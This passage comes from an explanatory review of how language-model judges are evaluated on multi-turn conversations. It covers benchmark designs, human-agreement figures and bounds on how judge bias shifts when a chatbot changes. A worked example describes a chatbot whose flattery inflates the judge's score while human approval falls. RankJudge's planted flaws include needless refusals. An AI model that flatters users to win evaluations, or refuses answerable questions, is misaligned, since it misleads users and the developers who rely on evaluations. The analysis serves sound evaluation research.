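| Preferred to MindTailor by GPT-4o mini | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Preferred to MindTailor by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 20% | 15% |
| Preferred to MindTailor by GLM-4.5-Air | 27% | 25% | 16% |
| Average rank from experts (1 is best) | 3.26 | 2.14 | 2.48 |
| Average rank from people seeking help | 2.96 | 2.58 | 2.42 |

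All three judges and both groups of people ranked MindTailor first, though the experts gave it an average rank of 2.12, barely ahead of MentalAgora. This supports the judges, since the paper's main claim holds whether the judges or the people do the rating. But with all three judges, the plain prompt did better against MindTailor than the other two methods did, while both groups of people ranked the plain prompt last.

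The judges' instructions may explain this, since they said to work out the person's preferences from earlier posts and choose the reply that fitted best. Only MindTailor and the plain prompt used those posts, so the judges may have rewarded replies for mentioning them. Both groups of people gave the plain prompt their lowest scores for helpfulness, which the judges' instructions didn't emphasise.

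The experts and the people seeking help also ranked MentalAgora and ES-VR differently. That could easily be chance, since the second group had only 50 people and the posts were different. The disagreement about the plain prompt is much larger and harder to dismiss.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree because both answers are acceptable. For example, one tenant might want a courteous letter to her landlord and another a firm one. Gera and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single "human preference", only many decisions that depend on the instructions, the culture and the person. In the MT-Bench study, voters who had disagreed with GPT-4 found its explanation reasonable three times out of four, which suggests that such disagreements may be common.

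Forcing raters to pick a winner can make the worse judge look better. For example, a test might have 100 pairs of letters. In 60 pairs one letter is clearly better, and in the other 40 the choice between a courteous letter and a firm one is a matter of taste. Raters always get the clear pairs right and choose the courteous letter in 70% of the others. A judge that gets every clear pair right but always prefers the firm letter in the others agrees with a rater on an average of 72 pairs. A judge that gets six clear pairs wrong but always prefers the courteous letter in the others agrees on an average of 82.

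The second judge partly deserves its higher score if the raters resemble the chatbot's users, because its taste is then useful information. Otherwise, the extra agreement only shows that the judge shares the raters' taste. Letting raters mark both letters as acceptable would separate the two kinds of pair. The first judge would then make no errors and the second would make six.

### A reference point from another task

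Some researchers compare a judge with a human agreement rate from a different study. For *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak used the rates from MT-Bench, 63% with ties and 81% without. Those rates came mostly from graduate students comparing answers to questions on subjects such as maths, coding and travel writing. They don't measure how often psychologists agree about replies to people in distress.

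The experts hadn't compared replies in pairs, so Han, Cho and Bak had to convert the experts' ratings into wins and losses. When the conversion used the experts' average scores, GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts 64% of the time with ties and 74% without. The main text compares these figures with those from MT-Bench and describes the 64% as a match. An appendix repeats the calculation with the experts' overall rankings, which are closer to what the judge had to decide, and the figures fall to 57% and 66%.

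Even 66% is less impressive than it sounds. MindTailor's average rank of 2.12 means that the experts preferred it to about 63% of its rivals, and GPT-4o mini preferred it about 80% of the time. Two raters with those habits would agree on about 58% of comparisons by chance, so the kappa is only about 0.2. (This is a rough estimate, because the 80% comes from all 798 posts and the experts saw 100.)

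The three judges agreed with one another on 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties. Han, Cho and Bak also set this range against the 81% from MT-Bench, and they take it as evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of judge. But agreement among the judges can't show that they are right, and all three rated the plain prompt unusually favourably.

The borrowed figures could just as well set too high a standard for the judges. The experts' averaged ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.645, even after some of them had re-rated the replies they disagreed about most. With five raters per average, that implies a correlation of only about 0.27 for a single rater. If psychologists disagree this much, 81% may be more than any judge could achieve.

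Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?*, recommend checking judges against human ratings of the particular task before using them. All five *MindTailor* experts ranked the same replies, so counting how often two experts preferred the same reply would have given a human agreement rate for this task without any new ratings.

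## Benchmarks that test judges on whole conversations

To test a judge, researchers need conversations and, for each one, a verdict to treat as correct. Several benchmarks since 2025 get these verdicts without asking people to rate new conversations, for example by reusing older preference labels or planting a flaw. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show how often a judge agrees with people about whole conversations.

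### Older labels on longer conversations

For *Amulet* (2025), Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues took conversations of at least four turns from three public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, WildFeedback and Nectar. Each item has one history and two alternative last replies, one of which is labeled as better in the dataset. The judge therefore reads a long conversation but compares only two replies, much as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench's second turns.

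The researchers tested whether ideas from linguistics would make GPT-4o a better judge. One of their prompts has it label every message with dialogue acts, which describe what the speaker is doing in that message. A user who writes "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" is giving positive feedback, thanking the assistant and asking a question. Users changed their mix of acts from one message to the next about 73% of the time. Another prompt has GPT-4o decide which reply better follows each of 12 maxims. These are rules of good conversation adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice, such as giving enough information but no unnecessary detail.

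GPT-4o judged each pair of replies in both orders and was counted right only if it picked the labelled reply both times, so random guessing would have scored 25%. On Anthropic's 460 test items, it scored 55.7% with a plain prompt, 59.8% with dialogue acts and 49.8% with maxims. Ramnath and colleagues then combined the prompts into a "jury", which scored 64.1%. The jury used the verdict with dialogue acts if it was the same in both orders, then the verdict with maxims if that was the same in both orders, and otherwise the verdict from a prompt that asked for an explanation.

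| Anthropic test items | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | 59.8% | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims | 62.6% | 9.1% | 28.3% |
| Full jury | 64.1% | 5.0% | 30.9% |

The improvement on these items is misleading. The jury decided about 50 items that the dialogue-act prompt had left undecided, getting about 20 right and 30 wrong. Choosing at random on the undecided items would have raised the dialogue-act prompt's score to about 68%, better than the jury and close to the 68.7% of the best reward model, which rarely ties because it scores each reply separately. On WildFeedback, Nectar and Anthropic's training data, the jury did better than chance, deciding between 57% and 68% of such items correctly.

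GPT-4o also scored much higher on WildFeedback and Nectar, at about 75% with the plain prompt. One reason may be that a judge matches another model's ranking more easily than a person's. Ramnath and colleagues presume that several language models generated and ranked the replies in their datasets. They also found many pairs whose replies were equivalent or equally plausible, though none of the datasets allows a tie. Without a human agreement rate for these pairs, GPT-4o's 56% on the Anthropic test items is hard to interpret.

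### One planted flaw

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids disputed preferences by using pairs of conversations in which the worse one is known in advance. Both conversations in a pair are about the same source, and one reply in one of them has a planted flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote both sides of every conversation, based on a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report.

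A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. With two conversations, three turns and seven types, a random guess would be right one time in 42. The requirement is meant to exclude judges that pick the right conversation for the wrong reason, since a plain agreement rate would count those picks as correct.

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, each from a turn-by-turn plan, because comparing the texts would have revealed a flaw edited into a copy of a good conversation. The plan for the worse conversation specifies which reply will be flawed and how. The plan for the better one puts the assistant in the same difficulty. When the flaw is an invented answer, for example, both users ask a question whose answer isn't in the source, and in the better conversation the assistant admits this. Some simulated users are sceptical,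 some are misinformed and some jump between subjects.

In one pair, the user asks whether certain indicator variables in a paper on image-generating networks are learned. One assistant correctly says that they aren't. The other assistant's answer contains the planted flaw, a needless refusal. It explains how the variables are set but says it can't tell whether training adjusts them, although the answer is in the paper.

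GPT-5.5 also verified the pairs, with the intended answer in front of it. There were three checks:

- The coherence check compares the plans with the intended flaw, the user's manner and the source. It removed 6 of the 1,200 pairs.
- The adherence check looks at whether the conversations follow their plans and whether the flaw appears in the planned reply and nowhere else. It removed 163.
- The grounding check takes every factual claim in the assistant's replies and looks for support in the source. Only the flawed reply may contain an unsupported claim. This check removed 210.

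That left 821 pairs. The researchers later dropped 118 that all the judges got right or all got wrong, 17 they had flagged themselves, and the hardest 5% of the rest.

| Planted flaw | Generated | Passed all three checks | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an earlier reply | 132 | 96 | 88 |
| Evades the question | 165 | 126 | 108 |
| Buries the answer in a muddle | 174 | 34 | 30 |
| Invents an answer | 180 | 156 | 104 |
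| Forgets an earlier instruction | 147 | 86 | 79 |
| Doesn't ask what an ambiguous question means | 231 | 178 | 103 |
| Refuses a question the source answers | 171 | 145 | 140 |
| Total | 1,200 | 821 | 652 |

Muddled replies were the hardest to produce. If GPT-5.5 rearranged the facts only slightly, the verifier rated the reply clear enough and rejected the pair. When it rearranged them too much, it tended to drop or distort a fact, which made the flaw look like a different type. The published set is therefore a weak test of whether judges notice poor organisation, which may well bother real users more than a needless refusal does.

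Tang and colleagues argue that one model can do both jobs because confirming a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. This is reasonable, but a verifier told where to look may also confirm a flaw that few readers would notice.

### How the 21 judges ranked

The researchers rated judges and pairs on a single scale using the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for chatbots. A judge beats a pair if it gets all three parts of the answer right. For a judge of strength θ_j and a pair of strength θ_q,

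probability that the judge is right = θ_j / (θ_j + θ_q).

In the published ratings, a judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds of judging it correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. The ratings imply that on a pair rated 1,500, Gemini would be right about 93% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. No person voted, so the ratings measure how well judges recover the planted answers, not how often they agree with users.

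A judge can find the flaw and still get a very low rating. On the pair about indicator variables, gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and the right turn but called the refusal an evasion, so it got no credit. Tang and colleagues concede that this reading was defensible. Weak judges generally overused the "evasion" label, in one case by 41.6 percentage points. But when the researchers stopped requiring judges to identify the type of flaw, the judges' ranking hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.97).

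The judges' ranking depended more on which model wrote the conversations. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer, which gave 107 usable pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with Gemini still first. The researchers call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a judge couldn't have favoured its own text over another model's. A more likely explanation is that a judge detects a flaw more easily when its criteria for that flaw match the writer's. If so, the "correct" answers depend partly on the writer's own criteria.

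The result also weakens another of the paper's conclusions. In the main experiment, Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts didn't close the gap. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to a capability limit that prompting can't fix. But Opus 4.7 did well on its own pairs, so the test probably caused at least part of it.

The ranking of judges also changed when they scored each conversation by itself from 1 to 10. On a sample of 100 pairs, the Spearman correlation with the pairwise ranking was 0.81. On average, Gemini scored the better conversation over 4 points higher than the flawed one, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. The best judge of pairs may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who uses single-answer grading to score sessions.

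Dropping the hardest 5% of pairs is questionable. Hard pairs are more likely to have wrong labels, but they are also the pairs that good judges get wrong, so the cut could hide mistakes that the strongest judges share. To support the cut, the researchers trained one small model on 100 pairs from the hardest fifth and another on 100 pairs from the easiest three fifths, and the second did more than twice as well. Bad labels could explain the difference, but a small model may also learn less from difficult examples. Putting the hardest pairs back barely changed the ranking, so the cut mainly affects claims about how accurate the judges are.

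### An audit with the answers on screen

Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the 703 pairs left after they removed the unanimous ones. They marked a pair as ambiguous if its flaw fitted more than one type, and as noise if it didn't match its label for another reason, such as a flaw in the better conversation. They flagged 17 pairs (14%). Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

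The raters' screen showed the intended answer, the plans, and the verdicts and reasoning of all 21 judges, with the planted flaw already opened and labelled. They were told to start with pairs that most judges had missed or had split on, to skim those on which the judges agreed with the label, and to look for a competing flaw wherever the strongest judges had chosen the "wrong" conversation. This finds bad labels efficiently, but it tends to find those that the judges' verdicts had already cast doubt on. A rater skimming a pair could easily have missed a wrong label that the judges agreed with. Each pair also had only one rater, so the audit can't show how often two people would agree.

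The sample was uniformly random according to the paper's main text, but according to the appendix, raters worked through pairs suspected of being noisy. If the sample was random, about 83 of the 583 unchecked pairs would have similar problems. Removing the hardest 5% cut only 34 pairs, so at least about 49 of the 652 published pairs would still be faulty. If the sample came from the suspect pairs, the unchecked pairs probably have fewer problems than that.

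### A planted flaw is not a preference

Even a perfectly accurate RankJudge label would show only which conversation contains the planted flaw. People asked which conversation they prefer will also weigh other differences between the two. In the third turn of the pair about image-generating networks, one user asks about a training trick and the other asks whether a comparison with an earlier method was fair. A reader could find the discussion of the training trick more useful and reasonably prefer that conversation despite its needless refusal.

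Planted flaws are in some ways a better test than preferences. A later reply may contradict an earlier one by changing "the main cause" to "one of several causes", and many readers would miss it. A judge that caught the contradiction would then agree less with those readers, even though it was right. RankJudge is therefore better evidence that a judge can notice such errors in a conversation than the MT-Bench votes are.

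RankJudge can't show whether a judge gives those errors the right weight, because each of its 652 pairs compares a conversation with one planted flaw to one with none. Two versions of a real chatbot will usually both have faults. One might write the tenant a stiff letter that mentions her six years in the flat, while the other writes a warm letter that leaves them out. To predict which version tenants would prefer, a judge has to weigh the faults as they would.

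### UPHELD and the scriptwriter's next line

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected human ratings on a much larger scale. For their dataset, UPHELD, professional writers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork wrote 800 conversations between a user and an assistant, on subjects such as choosing a phone, cooking a recipe or cancelling a subscription. The conversations average 5.6 turns, fewer than MT-Eval's seven, though the researchers call them long dialogues. Before each reply, raters read an average of 560 characters of history, or roughly a hundred words.

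Various models wrote the next reply at each point in a conversation, with the writers' text as the conversation history. Five people then compared each reply with the writer's, without knowing where either came from. They rated how similar the two were in content (from 1 to 5) and style (1, 3 or 5), and said whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue. There are 30,715 sets of five ratings, according to the data section.

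Two of the three ratings therefore measure how closely the model's reply resembles what one writer wrote next. In one example, a user shopping for a car starts discussing trucks. In the writer's version, the assistant names a best-selling truck and asks whether the user has test-driven one. The model's reply contains questions about passengers, fuel, budget and intended use. A rater gave it the lowest mark on all three criteria, including reasonableness, though many buyers would have found its questions more helpful.

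The rating instructions also penalised length. A reply with all the writer's information and some relevant extra detail could get at most 3 for content, and raters could mark a reply as unreasonable for being too wordy. GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-3.5, and the researchers think its longer, less engaging replies were the reason.

The table shows how strongly each automatic measure was associated with the human ratings. The researchers used different coefficients for different kinds of measure, so small differences between rows mean little.

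| Measure | Same content | Same style | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Similarity of meaning, computed from word patterns | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Random forest combining the measures | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

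The experiment by Subasic and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. With most of the prompts, the judge had to decide whether the model's reply gives the same information as the writer's, but the researchers compared the answers with ratings of style and reasonableness as well as content. They call these judges "reference-free" in the abstract, although every prompt includes the writer's reply. The prompt for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation also appears to be faulty. The judge had to say whether the "continuation" seems natural and human, but the prompt uses "continuation" to mean the writer's reply, so a judge that followed it literally would have assessed the writer's reply instead of the model's.

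Poor prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because judges given the raters' own instructions did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.36 for content, 0.21 for style and 0.08 for reasonableness. The reasonableness rating comes closest to an opinion of the reply's quality, but people called more than 80% of every real model's replies reasonable, which left little variation for any measure to predict.

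The raters also often disagreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.33. All five gave the same score to about a quarter of the replies, and the 1-to-5 judge matched that score on 63% of them. When only two of the five agreed on the most common score, the judge matched it 34% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the control replies, because raters agreed most about replies chosen at random and rewordings of the writer's own line, which are also easy for a judge to score.

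The researchers defend the use of a single reference reply by arguing that practical tasks mostly have one right answer. They had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD histories and then judge whether the two had similar content. It judged the content similar in 93% of the pairs, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But this mostly shows that GPT-4o gives similar answers when asked twice. Two people, or two different chatbots, could still handle the truck buyer quite differently.

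UPHELD's most useful result for developers is probably that the measure that agrees best with people on one set of conversations can be among the worst on another. A random forest, a statistical model trained to predict the human ratings from the other measures, had the highest correlations with those ratings on UPHELD. On replies from two other sets of conversations, its correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.23 and 0.32 for content, and from 0.61 to 0.04 and 0.22 for style. A support vector machine that combined the same measures was less accurate on UPHELD, but its correlation fell much less on the other two sets (from 0.55 to 0.49 and 0.54 for content).

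### Narrower questions for the judge

Some benchmarks make judging easier by replacing an overall verdict with specific questions. MultiChallenge, from the AI data company Scale, tests whether a chatbot follows instructions, remembers what the user said, stays consistent with itself and edits its earlier work reliably. Subasic and colleagues count 273 conversations in the benchmark and classify them as machine-written but checked by people. For each conversation, human annotators wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, and the judge's answer decides whether the model passes.

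In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel announced in *MultiChallenge Update* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had become the judge and that they had revised 54 of the tasks to make them less ambiguous. They report that the judge's agreement with people rose by more than 5 percentage points, which they credit to the new judge. They don't give the agreement rate itself, the number of replies that people rated or how often people agreed with one another.

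The revised tasks could explain a rise of that size. They make up about a fifth of the benchmark, so if agreement on them went from 70% to 95%, overall agreement would rise by 5 points even with the same judge. To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the judge, the researchers would have to report both judges' agreement on the same version of the tasks. Removing questions with several acceptable answers is sensible in a benchmark, but real conversations include such questions, so agreement may be lower there.

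Gemini 3 Pro leads the updated ranking with 65.67%, 2.26 points ahead of GPT-5.1. Because the lead is small and the judge is from the same model family as Gemini 3 Pro, it would be worth checking whether a judge from another company also ranks it first. Yes-or-no questions do leave less room for self-preference than overall ratings.

Hy-MultiTurn, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University, has 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns. The researchers studied real failures of a large Chinese chatbot, identified six recurring causes, and wrote or generated new conversations to test for each cause. In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers to keep at home. A good answer leaves out lilies and other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

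The correct answers come from authoritative references or from facts stated in the conversation, and the researchers set them before adding irrelevant turns as distractions. They split the answers into 6,317 criteria. A program checks one of the six task types. For the other five, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the average of the three. GPT-5.5 ranked first, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement.

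The three judges agreed with one another 94.1% of the time over 77,481 decisions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835. Ye and colleagues describe this as almost perfect agreement, and it shows that the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply them in the same way. However, the paper's reliability section compares the judges only with one another, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

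People would probably agree with the judges on many of these criteria too, because checking whether a list includes lilies, for example, takes little judgment. It is harder to tell whether users prefer the replies that meet more criteria.

The judges agreed closely on individual criteria, but their total scores still differed. Qwen gave scores 3 to 4 points higher than the other two judges did, and Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 8.7 points depending on the judge, which is more than the 6.4 points between first place and seventh. The judges still ranked the 22 tested set-ups almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98, so their differences in leniency must have affected most models in much the same way.

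### What people checked

A benchmark's human check may cover its tasks or simulated users rather than its judge. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a travel benchmark built from real requests to the Chinese map service Amap. A simulated user talks to the chatbot, and a judge scores each multi-turn session from 1 to 5 on planning, use of information, presentation and interaction with the user. People checked 100 requests from each of the benchmark's three parts and agreed with 95% to 97% of the labels for whether the chatbot can fulfil the request and whether it needs to ask the user anything first. These figures support the labels but don't measure agreement with the judge's scores.

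*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that correct health misinformation. Human annotators rated whether simulated users behaved according to their assigned profiles, such as a person with little health knowledge who firmly believes a false claim. A judge, Mistral Large, graded how well the chatbot adapted its corrections to the user, and its prompt included the user's profile. In one comparison, the researchers' method scored 0.72 out of 1, and a method that always asks a fixed set of questions scored 0.71. Even with realistic simulated users, the judge could have ranked the two methods in the wrong order by overrating the first by slightly more than 0.01.

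The table shows what people rated in the benchmarks with published figures, and whether they could see the judges' verdicts.

| Benchmark | What people rated | Sample | Result | Judges' verdicts visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet, Ramnath and colleagues | Which of two last replies is better | 460 pairs in Anthropic's test set | Jury matched the label in both orders on 64.1% | No, the labels already existed |
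| RankJudge, Tang and colleagues | Whether a pair of conversations matches its planted label | 120 pairs, one rater each | 17 pairs flagged | Yes, from all 21 judges |
| UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues | How closely a reply resembles the writer's, and whether it is reasonable | 30,715 sets of ratings, five raters each | Kappa of 0.33 between raters; judges' correlations for content 0.23 to 0.40 | No |
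| MultiChallenge, Gupta and Siegel | Whether the final reply passes its yes-or-no question | Not given | Agreement with the judge up by more than 5 points | Not stated |
| TravelBench, Cheng and colleagues | Whether a request has the right label | 100 requests from each of three parts | 95% to 97% agreement with the labels | The check didn't involve the judge |

UPHELD's raters worked independently of the judge but rated single replies. RankJudge's raters saw whole conversations, but they also saw the intended answers and every judge's reasoning.

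## What happens to a judge's accuracy when the chatbot changes

A judge's agreement rate on an old chatbot's sessions limits how wrong the judge can be about a new chatbot's sessions, but after a few turns the limit is too loose to be useful. In the studies that checked judges on different chatbots, results ranged from almost no change to a judge bias about four times as large.

### Estimates from logs before language-model judges

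Researchers were using logged conversations to evaluate new dialogue systems years before they had language models as judges. To test a system that booked hotels or restaurants, they usually took the user's messages from a log, had the new system write the replies, and checked by rule whether those replies gave the user everything requested. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the logged user messages may no longer fit the new replies, and that the rules don't check for this. They instead keep the logged replies up to a given turn and take only the next one from the new system. A trained model, the critic, then predicts how well the conversation would go if the new system continued from there. In a trial with users, these predictions correlated strongly with people's judgements.

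Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, reused human ratings of old conversations. If the new system would have a certain conversation three times as often as it occurs in the log, its rating counts three times. With *r* for a conversation's rating and *w* for its weight, the estimate for the new system is

sum of (*w* × *r*) / sum of *w*.

The weights are hard to get, so the researchers trained a language model to estimate them. They tested the method on 29 chatbots built for casual conversation, predicting each one's human scores from conversations people had with the other 28. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 with the real scores. When the researchers removed conversations with chatbots similar to the one being tested, the correlation fell to 0.65. Having less data may explain part of the drop, since using a random tenth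 of the conversation log lowered the correlation to 0.73.

No method of this kind can be accurate if the new system mostly has conversations that are rare in the log. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that the smallest achievable squared error grows with the square of the weights. They also describe a forerunner of today's judges, a model trained to predict human ratings. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when its training data included the chatbot under test and 0.13 when it didn't. Dialogue length alone had a correlation of 0.27.

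*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes off-policy evaluation as easier but less reliable than having people rate a system's own conversations. It recommends off-policy estimates mainly for early development, although two systems in its tests ranked among the best by both methods.

A judge can read the new chatbot's sessions directly, but the developer still has to extrapolate its accuracy from old ones.

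### How far the bias can move

Let *H* be 1 if people like a session and 0 if they don't, and let *J* be the judge's verdict on the same session. The judge bias is then the average of *J* − *H*. The difference is 0 when the judge and people agree, and +1 or −1 when they don't, so the average can't be further from zero than the share of disagreements:

size of the bias ≤ 1 − agreement rate.

A judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time can be off by at most 15 percentage points on the old policy's average, and it reaches that limit only if all its errors go in the same direction.

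The same limit applies to the new policy, but with the new agreement rate, which the developer doesn't know. To get a limit from the old rate, let *w* be the probability of a session under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A disagreement that made up 1% of the old policy's sessions makes up *w*% of the new one's. If *W* is the largest value of *w*, then

size of the bias under the new policy ≤ *W* × (1 − agreement rate under the old policy).

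*W* can be very large because a session's probability is a product over its turns, as Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Controllable User Simulation*. Each turn contributes the probability of the user's message given the history and the probability of the reply given the history and that message. The user's part is the same under both policies, assuming that the same kinds of people use both chatbots, so it cancels. This leaves

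*w* = product over turns of (new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply).

If the new policy is at most 1.5 times as likely as the old one to give any particular reply, the limit grows like this:

| Turns | Largest ratio, *W* | Limit on bias, 85% agreement | Limit on bias, 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 23 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 2.25 | 34 points | 2.3 points |
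| 4 | 5.1 | 76 points | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 7.6 | 114 points | 7.6 points |
| 8 | 25.6 | 384 points | 26 points |

With 85% agreement, the limit on the judge's bias is at least 100 points from the fifth turn on, so it rules nothing out, because no bias can exceed 100 points. After eight turns, a judge with 99% agreement could still be off by up to 26 points.

A ratio of 1.5 per reply is also modest for a language model. If the new chatbot is 5% more likely to choose each word of a 100-word reply, the ratio for that reply is already about 130. If the old chatbot never asked the tenant where she lived and the new one does, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit.

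This is a worst case. To reach it, the judge's errors would all have to fall, in the same direction, on the sessions whose probability rises the most. The actual change in bias has an exact formula, provided that the old policy could have had every session the new one has. Because *w* averages 1 over the old policy's sessions,

new bias − old bias = covariance of *w* and (*J* − *H*) over the old policy's sessions.

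If the judge's errors are unrelated to what the new policy does more often, the covariance is zero and the bias stays the same however large the ratios are. If the judge tends to overrate the sessions that become more common, the bias rises. Whether a judge remains accurate therefore depends on which sessions it gets wrong, but an agreement rate measures only how many it gets wrong.

### A new chatbot that flatters

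Suppose a chatbot's sessions are either plain or flattering. People and a judge rate them as follows:

| | Plain sessions | Flattering sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People like | 70% | 30% |
| Judge likes | 70% | 90% |
| Judge agrees with people | 90% | 40% |

The judge wrongly rates 5% of plain sessions as good and another 5% as bad, so the errors cancel out and its average rating is correct. When the chatbot flatters the user, the judge wrongly rates 60% of sessions as good and none as bad.

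Only 10% of the old chatbot's sessions are flattering, compared with 60% of the new one's. Nothing else changes, so the averages can be calculated from the table. For example, the judge likes 70% of the new chatbot's non-flattering sessions and 90% of its flattering ones, for an average of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 90% = 82%.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.24 |
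| Judge's average | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Human approval | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Judge bias | +0.06 | +0.36 |

The judge's score rises by ten points, while human approval falls by twenty. Before the release, the developer had no obvious reason for concern, because the judge's 85% agreement rate matched GPT-4's well-known figure on MT-Bench without ties, and its kappa of 0.65 was respectable. Subtracting the old bias of 0.06 from the new score gives 0.76, which would correct little of the error.

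Flattering sessions are six times as common under the new version, so the formula allows a bias of up to 6 × 15 = 90 points. The actual bias is 36 points. Suppose the new version had instead improved by getting more of the law right in plain sessions, while the share of flattering sessions and the pattern of errors stayed the same. The judge's bias would then have stayed at six points, and its verdict on the new version would have been correct.

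The old chatbot's sessions already contained evidence of the problem. In a sample of 300 rated by people, about 30 would have been flattering, and the judge would have been wrong about 18 of those, always in the chatbot's favour. A developer who separated flattering sessions from the rest could have reweighted the human ratings to match the new chatbot's mix, as Jiang and colleagues did with whole conversations, and estimated human approval at about 0.46.

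That estimate would have a margin of error of about ten points, because it depends heavily on 30 sessions. Rating 300 of the new chatbot's sessions would reduce the margin to about six points. Reweighting also works only if the developer thinks to separate sessions by flattery and the new chatbot's flattering sessions are like the old one's. If only 1% of the old sessions had been flattering, the developer would have had about three flattering sessions to learn from.

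### One judge and two memory systems

A judge's agreement with people can change from one chatbot to another without the judge becoming less accurate. GPT-4's agreement with voters on MT-Bench, for instance, ranged from 70% to nearly 100% depending on which two models it compared. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a more puzzling case in *ES-MemEval*. Their benchmark tests chatbots that give emotional support over many sessions, and GPT-4o rates the conversations from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support.

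One study checked the judge on two versions of the same chatbot, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One version had the user's full history in its prompt, while the other retrieved the four most relevant past sessions. People rated 30 dialogues.

| | Full history | Retrieved sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |
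| Average distance from the human score | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Judge's average score | 4.37 | 4.90 |

The judge looks much worse on the second version in the first two rows, but better in the next two. The researchers attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, since people gave nearly all the dialogues top marks. They are probably right. The percentages fit 21 and 26 exact matches out of 30, which would leave only four mismatches for the second version. With scores this skewed, four mismatches are enough to explain the low kappa.

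A developer choosing between the two versions needs to know the judge's bias for each, which the paper doesn't report. The bias can't be larger than the average error, though, which is 0.40 for the first version and 0.17 for the second. If the judge underrated the first version by 0.40 and overrated the second by 0.17, the second version's reported lead of 0.53 would disappear. That would require nearly all the errors to be underratings for the first version and overratings for the second, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

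The same paper also has results without a ceiling effect. When GPT-4o marked answers to factual questions about the user's history, its kappa with people was similar for the two versions, at 0.72 and 0.69. On summaries of the user's history, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.60, while the Spearman correlation was 0.66 for both. A change in the judge's leniency could explain this, but people checked only 40 summaries, so the difference could also be due to chance.

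### People playing the part of the chatbot

Replacing the model with a person is about as large a change as possible. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this in *SOTOPIA*, a set of role-playing tasks in which two characters pursue private goals, such as selling a car for at least $3,400. Language models played most of the characters and people played the rest. Human raters and GPT-4 then scored each character in 200 sessions. The human raters did not know which characters people had played.

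The table shows the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

| What the score measures | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Effect on the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |

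GPT-4's scores for reaching the goal correlated equally well with human scores whether it was judging people or GPT-4, even though people wrote an average of 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 wrote 45.5. This is good evidence that a judge can remain useful after a large change in style, at least when the question is fairly concrete. The correlation for social rules rose in Zhou and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that the correlations dropped on every measure except the goal.

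The drops are hard to interpret. The researchers collected only 60 sessions with a human player, all on tasks they had selected for difficulty. The correlations may have dropped because the people's scores varied less than the models' scores. Correlations also can't show whether GPT-4 scored one group more generously. Across all the sessions, its scores were more often above the human average than below it.

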